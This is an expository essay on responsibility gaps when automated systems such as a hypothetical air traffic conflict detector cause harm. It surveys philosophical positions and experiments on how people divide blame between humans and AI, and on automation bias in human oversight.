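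Many people can be in the driver's position when a self-driving vehicle crashes, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. The same is true of version C. The engineers who trained the detector and the manager who authorised it had a duty to guard against collisions and helped to cause this one. The controller had the same duty but, under Kiener's conditions, is answerable only if their action or inaction contributed to the collision.

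Kiener's account gives bereaved families people who are answerable to them, which a finding of "no fault" would not. But there may still be nobody to blame, because all these people might show that they took due care. Kiener also acknowledges that dealing with so many answerable people would be a practical problem. A family that received forty explanations could reasonably feel that nobody had really answered for the death.

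One way to avoid this is to decide in advance who will be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever a military robot does. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) describe accepting responsibility for what nobody can predict as a moral gambit, because the person hopes that the weapon will act as intended while knowing that it may not. They consider it permissible for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones.

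As with Wood's handlers, accepting responsibility in advance can settle who must explain a harm but not who deserves blame. A mother who promises to take the blame for her son's vandalism does not become the vandal, though she may be at fault for something else, such as giving him the paint. Similarly, an executive who signs for the detector in version C may deserve blame for signing if the risk was too high. The person who signs must also have the power to refuse.

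*Find the Gap* attacks premise 1 more directly, arguing that people often act with incomplete knowledge and control, yet others still hold them responsible. If every such shortfall removed responsibility, human life would be full of responsibility gaps even without machines. The paper treats responsibility as a flexible set of social practices, justified partly because they help people become more responsible. For instance, blaming an employer for a collision might make other employers test their detectors more carefully.

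Deterrence is a good reason for demanding high standards, but a weaker one for blaming a particular person. Punishing an innocent manager might make other managers more careful, but it would still be unfair. Porter and colleagues' conditions of foresight and real choice protect people from this unfairness, so giving them up for the sake of deterrence would be a mistake. The conditions could still be applied to the general risk instead of the exact heading.

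### Whether the harm calls for blame at all

Several philosophers reject premise 5 or doubt its importance. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises the argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) that such gaps do not exist. If investigators can trace responsibility to people, those people can answer for the harm and there is no gap. If they cannot, and a machine is not a fitting target of blame, the demand that someone take the blame has no basis, and there is still no gap.

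The second half of this argument shows that a demand for blame can be mistaken. People who lose a relative to lightning may want somebody to blame, but that does not mean anybody should be blamed. A collision in version C is different because people built the detector and chose to use it, so the demand for blame seems reasonable even when each of them has an excuse. Tigard can say that this demand is mistaken, but he then needs to explain to the families why a death caused by people's decisions should count as nobody's fault.

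Tigard thinks existing moral practices can deal with harm caused by AI systems, because people can take measures against designers, programmers or users afterwards, or try to improve how the technology behaves in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a 2025 paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, questions both responses. It argues that, because networks are so opaque, it is unclear how anyone could make sure that measures against designers match the harm a network caused. It adds that fixing a faulty network does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

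Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are blameless and that blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Engineers can test for a control gap before anyone dies, which they cannot do for blame. For example, they can measure how often the detector sends aircraft towards each other.

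Their view depends heavily on what risk is acceptable. A manufacturer might accept one fatal error in ten million headings, while passengers might expect the detector to be safer than a human controller. Until a regulator or someone else sets a standard, nobody can say whether a collision was blameless or the result of a control gap.

A 2025 paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others, an epistemic responsibility gap and a control misalignment. The names suggest a useful distinction for investigators. If there are no logs of a collision, someone may well be responsible even though nobody can find out who. Better records would help with that problem, but they would not give an employer the control it should have had and lacked.

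Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one, because the words "responsibility" and "gap" already imply that something is wrong. This objection is about wording, since Königs could keep his view and talk instead about "harms for which nobody is to blame". The two would still have to discuss how much such harms matter.

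Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People often face tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss, and making the choice can be a heavy burden. They can pretend that the choice was not tragic, take responsibility for it, or leave it to someone else, who then bears the burden. If they leave it to a machine, nobody has to bear it. For example, if a detector could save only one of two aircraft, letting it choose might spare a controller a lifetime of guilt.

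This may be a real benefit, but it applies to few cases in air traffic control. In the version C collision, the detector missed a third aircraft, which was a mistake and not a tragic choice. Even when a choice is tragic, somebody has to decide beforehand what the machine should prioritise. If nobody admits to making that decision, the passengers cannot object to it.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* takes nearly the opposite position for medicine. It recommends that people voluntarily share responsibility, including when a radiologist defers to a system whose reasoning nobody can check. Patients might prefer a doctor who accepts responsibility to one who says the computer decided, but accepting it would not make the diagnosis any easier to check.

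Some of this disagreement is older than AI, and more research on neural networks will not settle it. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces it to differing views of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If resentment helps determine who is responsible, widespread anger at a manufacturer bears on whether it is responsible, but if resentment is appropriate only towards those who already meet independent conditions for responsibility, the anger may be mistaken.

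### Four kinds of gap

People want more than blame after an accident. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the culpability gap Matthias described is just one of four connected problems. The other three are gaps in two kinds of accountability and in a duty that applies before any harm occurs. The last column applies their definitions to the controller example.

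| Gap | What is missing | Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the wrong | A road crash that nobody individually could predict or prevent | Everyone involved has a valid excuse for the collision |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient | The controller cannot tell a pilot why the aircraft had to turn |
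| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to the public | A government that relies on private AI systems for its decisions | A public air traffic service cannot explain the heading because a private company keeps the details secret |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to act on it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits | The manufacturer and the employer each assume that the other has tested the detector in storms |

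The gaps need different remedies. Logging the detector's inputs may help close both gaps in accountability, but it will not get the system tested in storms. Naming a manager to oversee those tests could close the gap in active responsibility, but would not make a heading easier to explain. In version C, active responsibility matters most because people can still prevent the collision at that stage.

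Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise three common attitudes to the responsibility gap. Fatalism, which they attribute to Matthias and Sparrow, treats the gap as new and intractable. Deflationism treats it as a false problem, and solutionism relies on a single technical or legal fix. Explainable AI, for example, gives people a reason for an output but doesn't ensure that anyone will ask for it or listen. Strict liability can compensate a victim's family even if no engineer feels responsible for preventing another collision.

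A gap in culpability would matter in practice because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful. Victims may also be less likely to receive compensation and may look for a scapegoat.

### Many hands and responsible groups

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning. When many people contribute to a result, it can be impossible to find one who meets the conditions for blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. An automated car adds more contributors, such as software suppliers, regulators and the other drivers whose data the system learned from. It also adds technical opacity, so even someone who knows what each contributor did may be unable to tell which contributions mattered.

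Suppose in version C an engineer left storms out of the training data because the contract covered only normal weather. A manager then assumed the detector would switch itself off in a storm, and a regulator approved it based on tests in clear skies. Each made a small, understandable mistake, or perhaps none. The collision happened because nobody was responsible for checking how the three decisions fitted together.

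One response is to spread responsibility over a wider group. Nyholm describes a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that all users of automated cars should share it through a tax or compulsory insurance. Every user creates the same kind of risk, and those whose cars hit someone differ from the rest only in their bad luck. This is a fair way to pay for accidents, but Nyholm adds that it may not satisfy people who want an individual punished, a problem Danaher calls a retribution gap.

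Another response is to hold an organisation responsible in its own right. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can properly be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and has the control needed to choose between them. Many companies meet these conditions because they have procedures for gathering evidence and making decisions, but the users of automated cars don't, since they have no way of deciding anything together.

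On this account, a controller and a conflict detector are unlikely to form a responsible group by themselves. In version C, the detector sends the heading without consulting the controller, and the two have no procedure for weighing reasons together. Even a closer team, in which the detector explained its proposals and the controller corrected them, might lack the authority to change its own rules. The organisation that employs the controller has that authority. It can review near misses, restrict the detector and decide whether to keep using it, so it is a much better candidate than the team.

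An AI member could make a group less fit to be responsible. If the employer relied on the detector so completely that no one there could judge a heading, it would lose some of the understanding that List and Pettit require. Responsible organisations therefore need people who can question the system, whether or not those people approve each heading.

According to Danaher's summary, List has also suggested that some AI systems might resemble group agents closely enough to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility themselves. This would contradict premise 4. The comparison has some force against Sparrow. If responsibility required the ability to suffer as a person does, companies could not be responsible, yet people blame them and courts fine them.

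But a company owns property and its members can change how it behaves after a fine, whereas a conflict detector, like the car in Cañas's example, could not face consequences. An insurance fund in the detector's name would draw only on the manufacturer's or the employer's money.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci address the four gaps with meaningful human control, a theory that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It draws on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, which Matthias also used. Neither of its two conditions, tracking and tracing, requires a person to approve each act.

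Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. In version C, the detector should therefore change its headings when there is a good reason to, such as sparing an aircraft that is short of fuel a long detour. A detector that based its headings only on the distance between aircraft would fail the condition, even if the controller had an override button.

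The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The controller in version C could meet this condition after proper training, but so could a safety manager who never enters the control room.

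Under this theory, control therefore depends on more than whether a person is in the loop. Version A could fail if the controller approved every heading without understanding the detector, while version C could pass if the detector responded to the right reasons and a well-informed manager took responsibility for it. The theory improves on principles that require human control without specifying its purpose, and researchers have since derived design properties from it.

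The tracing condition requires one person who knows enough, so it is hard to meet when knowledge is divided. The manufacturer's engineers may understand the network and the safety manager the local traffic, but neither understands both. The employer could meet the condition by training the manager or by refusing to use a detector that no single person could understand well enough. With a very large neural network, it may be unclear how much understanding would be enough.

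Tracking is also difficult because people disagree about which reasons are relevant and whose should come first. An airline may want the shortest route, residents may want less noise and the controller may want a manageable workload. A designer also cannot prove that the detector will respond properly in every situation, so tracking is likely to be a matter of degree. After a collision, the theory can show that the employer used a system it did not adequately control. If both conditions were largely met and the detector still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, the culpability gap would remain.

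In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) is wary of treating responsibility as something to design into a weapon. She thinks the large literature on the responsibility gap has not resolved it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Debate has moved towards making systems comply with the law, but an attack can be lawful without being ethical. She describes responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must regard everyone it affects as human, not as data points.

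This is close to Kiener's idea that the driver owes the parents an answer, and it explains what would be missing if a commander replied to a bereaved family with a certificate of compliance. It is less helpful for deciding who should reply. Schwarz also wants people to ask whether their present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future. That question applies to the decision to build a weapon as well as to its design, because a weapon could track its commander's reasons perfectly and still make it easier to start a war.

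## Experiments on how people divide blame between a person and an AI system

Psychologists run experiments to find out whom people blame for a harm, which is a separate question from the philosophical one of who deserves blame. Participants usually read a short invented case, called a vignette, and rate how responsible the person and the AI system are. Researchers give each group a different version of the story, so they can attribute differences in the average ratings to what they changed.

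Some of these experiments suggest that participants blame a person less when an AI system is involved, and others suggest that they blame the person more. Much of this disagreement comes from what each experiment compares.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies about errors in processing bank loans. Each participant read about a person who worked with either an AI system or a human colleague. In every version, an investigation found the team responsible but did not establish which member caused the error. Participants then used sliders to divide 100 points of responsibility between the two. The table shows the average number of points they gave to the person.

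| Study | Participants | Imagined error | Who the person was | Points with an AI partner | Points with a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination against applicants | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (same study) | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
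| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 | Discrimination against applicants | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | (same study) | Discrimination against applicants | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The person received between 7 and 14 more points with an AI partner than with a human one. (For the falsified information, the paper gives the average with an AI partner as 64.59 in one place and 65.59 in another, so the largest difference is either 13 or 14 points.)

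In Study 1, participants with an AI partner accepted slightly less than half of the responsibility, though still more than participants with a human partner did. Answers also varied more when the partner was an AI system. In the falsification case, the standard deviation was 22.7 points with an AI partner and 10.8 with a human one. When both employees were human and nothing distinguished them, most participants answered near the middle of the scale.

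Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI system as limited by instructions, technical restrictions and a narrow role, so the person seems to be the only team member who could have acted differently. In Study 2, participants compared the two members' autonomy on a 100-point scale. The person scored about 71 when paired with an AI system and 53 when paired with a colleague. Across the two errors, having an AI partner raised the responsibility assigned to the person by 12.2 points, and the difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points.

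More than half of the effect therefore needs another explanation. Participants rated autonomy after they assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted their view of the AI system to fit the blame they had just given. Two other explanations had less support. Participants did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth when their partner was an AI system, and their ratings of how much of a mind the partner had did not predict how they divided responsibility.

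Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies (publish their analysis plan beforehand), but they have made the data and code public. All four studies used imagined office work. In Study 2, the severity of the harm made no difference, but the worse of the two errors was lending people too much money, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a death.

The sliders also covered only two parties, so participants could not assign anything to the bank that set up the team or the company that supplied the AI system. If participants in a similar study of the air traffic example could also choose the employer, the controller's extra points might shrink or disappear.

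### When a person and a machine share control

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) describes five studies of hypothetical crashes that kill pedestrians. In the shared-control cars, a main driver controls the car while a second driver monitors and can intervene. Either driver can be a human or a machine. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily.

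When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver. In some stories, the main driver correctly stayed on course, but the second driver intervened and swerved into a pedestrian. In Study 2 of an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), the average blame score for wrongly intervening was 78 for a machine and 83 for a human. The driver who had done nothing wrong scored below 25 in both cases.

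The results changed when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. In each of the first two studies, the human then scored about 17 points higher than the machine on a measure combining ratings of blame and causal responsibility. The table gives the average scores for such crashes in Study 2, which had 779 participants, and for two cars with only one driver.

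| Car | Human in the car | Car or its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A human drives alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| A human drives, a machine monitors | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| A machine drives, a human monitors | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| A machine drives alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Participants blamed a human who only monitored the machine nearly as much as one who drove alone. The machine's blame score was also 16 points lower when a human monitored it than when the car drove itself. A moral crumple zone would produce this pattern, although some blame was fair because the story made it the human's job to intervene.

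The passenger of a fully automated car received a blame score of 33, despite taking no part in the driving. But the maker of an ordinary car scored 36 for a crash caused by its human driver. Participants may give some blame to anyone the question mentions, so the passenger's score does not necessarily mean that people blame passengers. The controller in version C might receive more blame than a passenger, since controllers have a duty to watch the traffic.

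The gap in blame between human and machine was much smaller in some of the later studies. It was 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and 10.7 points when 375 participants read realistic newspaper articles about a crash. When Awad and Levine's team repeated the newspaper study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was only 2.6 points. Most demographic groups still blamed the human slightly more. The team warns that juries could let manufacturers off too lightly when both drivers make mistakes, but its largest study only weakly supports that prediction.

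A person's share of the blame also depends on how much power the person had over the decision. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 adults one of three stories about a legal decision that turned out to be inappropriate. In the first story, the AI system organised documents and a human reviewer made the recommendation. In the second, the system made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the third, the system did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

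On a 7-point scale, the reviewer's responsibility rating fell from 5.6 in the first story to 4.4 in the second and 3.9 in the third. The AI system's rating rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then 4.8, so it exceeded the reviewer's only in the third story. These large differences suggest that people make allowances for someone with little power, at least when the story is explicit about it. But Liu and Li changed the system's tasks, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene together, so they cannot tell which of these mattered. Their records are also too incomplete to reconstruct why 18 of the 318 candidate records did not reach the analysis.

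### Why blame sometimes moves towards the machine

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people held a driver less responsible when an AI system assisted. In their main study, 746 people read about a driver at a junction with poor visibility, where another car was approaching with right of way. The driver's AI assistant was either switched off or giving instructions, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

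Participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash when the assistant was on than when it was off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating was 137 points higher if it was on, and the two ratings were nearly equal. Participants gave the assistant much more credit for a success than blame for a failure. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, and participants held it responsible even though most regarded it as a tool.

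A follow-up study with 194 people replaced the AI assistant with a warning device that did not use AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility shifts only when AI is involved, but this is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The driver's rating was still 17 points lower with the device on (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 29 points), although the effect was not significant in the main statistical model. The clearer difference from the AI study was that the device's own rating did not rise when it was on. People may excuse a driver a little when any warning device is on, but they seem to hold the device itself responsible only when it uses AI.

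These findings are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues because the comparisons differ. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an active AI assistant with one who did not, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. An AI system may reduce the blame placed on a person who would otherwise have acted alone, but by less than a human colleague would. The crash studies are consistent with this, since the human driver scored 76 alone and 70 to 73 when sharing control with a machine.

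Who acted last explains little of the difference. When both drivers made mistakes, the second driver's blame score ranged from 7 points below the main driver's to 2 points above it across the five studies. Knowing who made the mistake had a far greater effect. In the bank scenarios, participants weren't told this and could judge only by the two members' roles. In the crashes with a single mistake, by contrast, a machine at fault received about as much blame as a human at fault.

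### Judging oneself and judging others

Study 4 by Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people protect themselves by blaming the machine. Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged Jo. Those who imagined being the employee took 8 to 10 points less responsibility than the others gave Jo. But an AI partner increased the person's share by a similar amount in both cases, 10.3 points for oneself and 9.0 for Jo.

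Judging as a participant rather than an observer seems to change how much blame people assign to the person, but not how having an AI partner affects that blame. After a collision, a controller and an investigator could therefore disagree about the controller's share of the blame even if they agreed on every fact.

Accepting blame for an invented bank error is also much easier than accepting it for a real collision, after which a controller could lose their career or be prosecuted. Shame or grief could instead lead a controller to accept too much blame. To measure operators' own sense of responsibility, researchers would need to have them work with a system, make decisions and see the results. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people said, and suggest studying whether people report errors, apologise or accept sanctions.

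### Doctors who reject an AI system's advice

When a person makes the final decision, others may also judge whether that person should have listened to the AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist sued after missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. One group read a version that did not mention AI, and the other four groups were each given different information about it.

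The study appeared in *NEJM AI*, and the figures here come from AZmed, which sells radiology AI software. When the radiologist missed the brain bleed but the AI system had flagged it, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the system had missed it too. For the chest abnormality, a lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. When participants learned that half of the system's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a flagged bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

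Participants could reasonably treat the system's alarm as a sign that the bleed was visible on the scan. The effect of the error rate is harder to justify. If half the alarms are false, an alarm still means an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Participants may have taken the figure mainly as a sign that the system was unreliable.

The order of the work also affects blame. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the system had, or twice, before and after seeing the system's result. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan once, compared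 with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

In both versions, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Penn State, where some of the researchers work, says the study did not examine why the second reading helped. Perhaps it made the radiologist look more careful or showed that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would also reduce blame when the AI system misses the abnormality.

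Doctors may judge each other in a similar way. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) presented 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians with the case of a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a 7-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The study repeated and extended *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an American experiment from March 2020 that recruited 2,000 people.

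American adults and German physicians rated doctors who rejected a recommendation for the standard dose 0.7 points lower than doctors who accepted it, and German adults rated them 0.5 points lower. But the doctors who rejected it also departed from standard care, which alone might explain the lower ratings. A better test compares two doctors who both gave the standard dose, one following the AI system's advice and one going against it. American adults rated the doctor who went against the advice 0.4 points lower, and German adults rated that doctor 0.3 points lower. The physicians' ratings differed by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

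When the system recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally, although the test could only rule out medium or larger differences. The physicians acted as expert witnesses judging an imagined colleague, so their answers do not show how responsible they would feel for their own patients. Those answers are still relevant to liability in Germany, where courts often rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint.

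The medical studies suggest that rejecting an AI system's advice can be risky for a doctor even when it is a reasonable decision. The pilots' organisations raise a similar concern, that people will choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards. In every case, however, participants knew that the patient had come to harm. They were never asked to judge a doctor who rejected bad advice and saved the patient, which is the situation where human control is most useful.

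### Using the results to write a principle

These ratings do not show who deserves blame, because blame is fair when someone could foresee the harm and had a real choice, and participants can ignore both conditions. In the crash studies, for instance, ratings of blame were almost the same as ratings of causal responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues go too far when they say that the correct answer in their bank cases was an even split of the blame. That would make sense for two employees, but it assumes that an AI system can deserve blame as a colleague can. If it cannot, some or all of its half may belong to the bank or the supplier rather than the person.

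The results help predict when people will apply a principle unfairly. People may put extra blame on the human in the team when the evidence is unclear, but when they know who made the mistake, they mostly blame whoever made it. This strengthens the case for the detailed records that the pilots' organisations want, and for a principle that explicitly requires investigators to examine the decisions of the employer and the manufacturer.

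A principle that lets people override a system should also protect those who do so carefully. For instance, it could let a controller record a brief reason for rejecting a suggested heading, and require investigators to judge the decision by what the controller knew at the time. Without such protection, controllers could learn to accept doubtful headings because agreeing with the system is easier to defend.

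If there is time, a controller could also choose a heading before seeing the detector's proposal, as the radiologist did in the version with two readings. This might make the controller look more careful after an accident, but the radiology study measured blame, not the accuracy of the readings. An employer would need to test whether the extra step prevents mistakes before requiring it, because the delay could cause mistakes in busy airspace.

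## Experiments on whether people can understand and oversee the system

An extra check prevents mistakes only if the person doing it notices when the system is wrong. Most of the proposals assume that an informed person with the power to intervene will notice, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on the same assumption. Experimenters have tested that assumption by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they accept it.

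Accepting a system's bad recommendation is one form of automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call this an error of commission. An air traffic controller makes this error by sending a bad heading because the conflict detector proposed it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example by overlooking two converging aircraft that the detector did not flag. Most of the experiments below cover only errors of commission.

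### Doctors given faulty advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

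*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given faulty advice on three of six patients scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given only correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the second group. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients for whom both had correct advice, the first group was right only about 62% of the time on the other three.

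According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Their training and freedom to ignore the system were not enough to protect them, even though they had over 12 minutes per patient, far longer than a controller has to decide on a heading. But the trial had no group without AI, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of the correct help that the other group received.

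An earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation but found much larger drops. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

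A hospital is unlikely to keep a system that is wrong 30% of the time, but rarer errors may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments in which the system is often wrong could therefore underestimate automation bias in a reliable system.

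*Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared people who worked alone with people who had help from a simulated AI system. Participants classified images by the proportions of dark and light cells, and the system's recommendation was always wrong for one kind of image. People working alone misclassified 4% of those images, while people with the system's help misclassified 35%. Another group had the same help and a warning that the system could err, and they misclassified 32%. The warning made little difference, even though the right answer was visible on the screen the whole time.

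Good advice can still outweigh this harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographic images before and after seeing the system's decision and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback. If a system with these effects were right 90% of the time, accuracy across all participants would rise by about 11.6 points, even though people would do worse on the cases it got wrong. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would not detect this weakness in its oversight.

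People may also have doubts and accept the advice anyway. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who followed right advice more than wrong advice and relied mainly on their own judgement. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, so they could compare the system's answer with their own. An employer that surveyed its controllers about trust would learn little about which recommended headings they would reject.

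### Soldiers and civilians identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the national-security judgements of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

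People switched in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident about it.

Their measure counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. A person who switches to the right answer is using the advice well, so the curve is much better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who is misled by it.

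Kahn and colleagues separated the two when they repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the original sample who had attended university, and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The comparison group switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%.

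Those percentages include rounds in which the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Even these figures may be low, because someone whose first answer was wrong did not count as misled.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets did no better on algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine. Both groups kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure seems to include people who were already right, so it probably overstates the aversion.

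### Whether two are better than one

Human oversight improves performance only if the person and the system together do better than whichever of them is better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of over 100 experiments and found that, on average, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) on Hedges' g, an effect size similar to Cohen's d.

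Combining people with an AI system improved performance when the people were better at the task than the system, and reduced it when the system was better. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its user 70%. If the user can't tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, most of the answers they override will be right. To improve on the system, the user needs to know when it is wrong, and the experiments with faulty advice cast doubt on whether people can.

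*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, which earlier experiments had mostly not used. AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, close to the 0.64 in the 2024 analysis. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone, with an effect size of 0.35.

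The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is informative. But Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and the experiments that measured AI alone may differ from the rest. The comparison is also slightly biased against human–AI combinations, because it sets them against the higher of the person's and the system's scores, which will tend to be inflated somewhat by chance.

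These averages are a poor reason to remove the controller, because they give fatal and harmless errors the same weight and don't cover what happens when the system stops working. But they do undermine the idea that adding a human automatically makes a good system safer.

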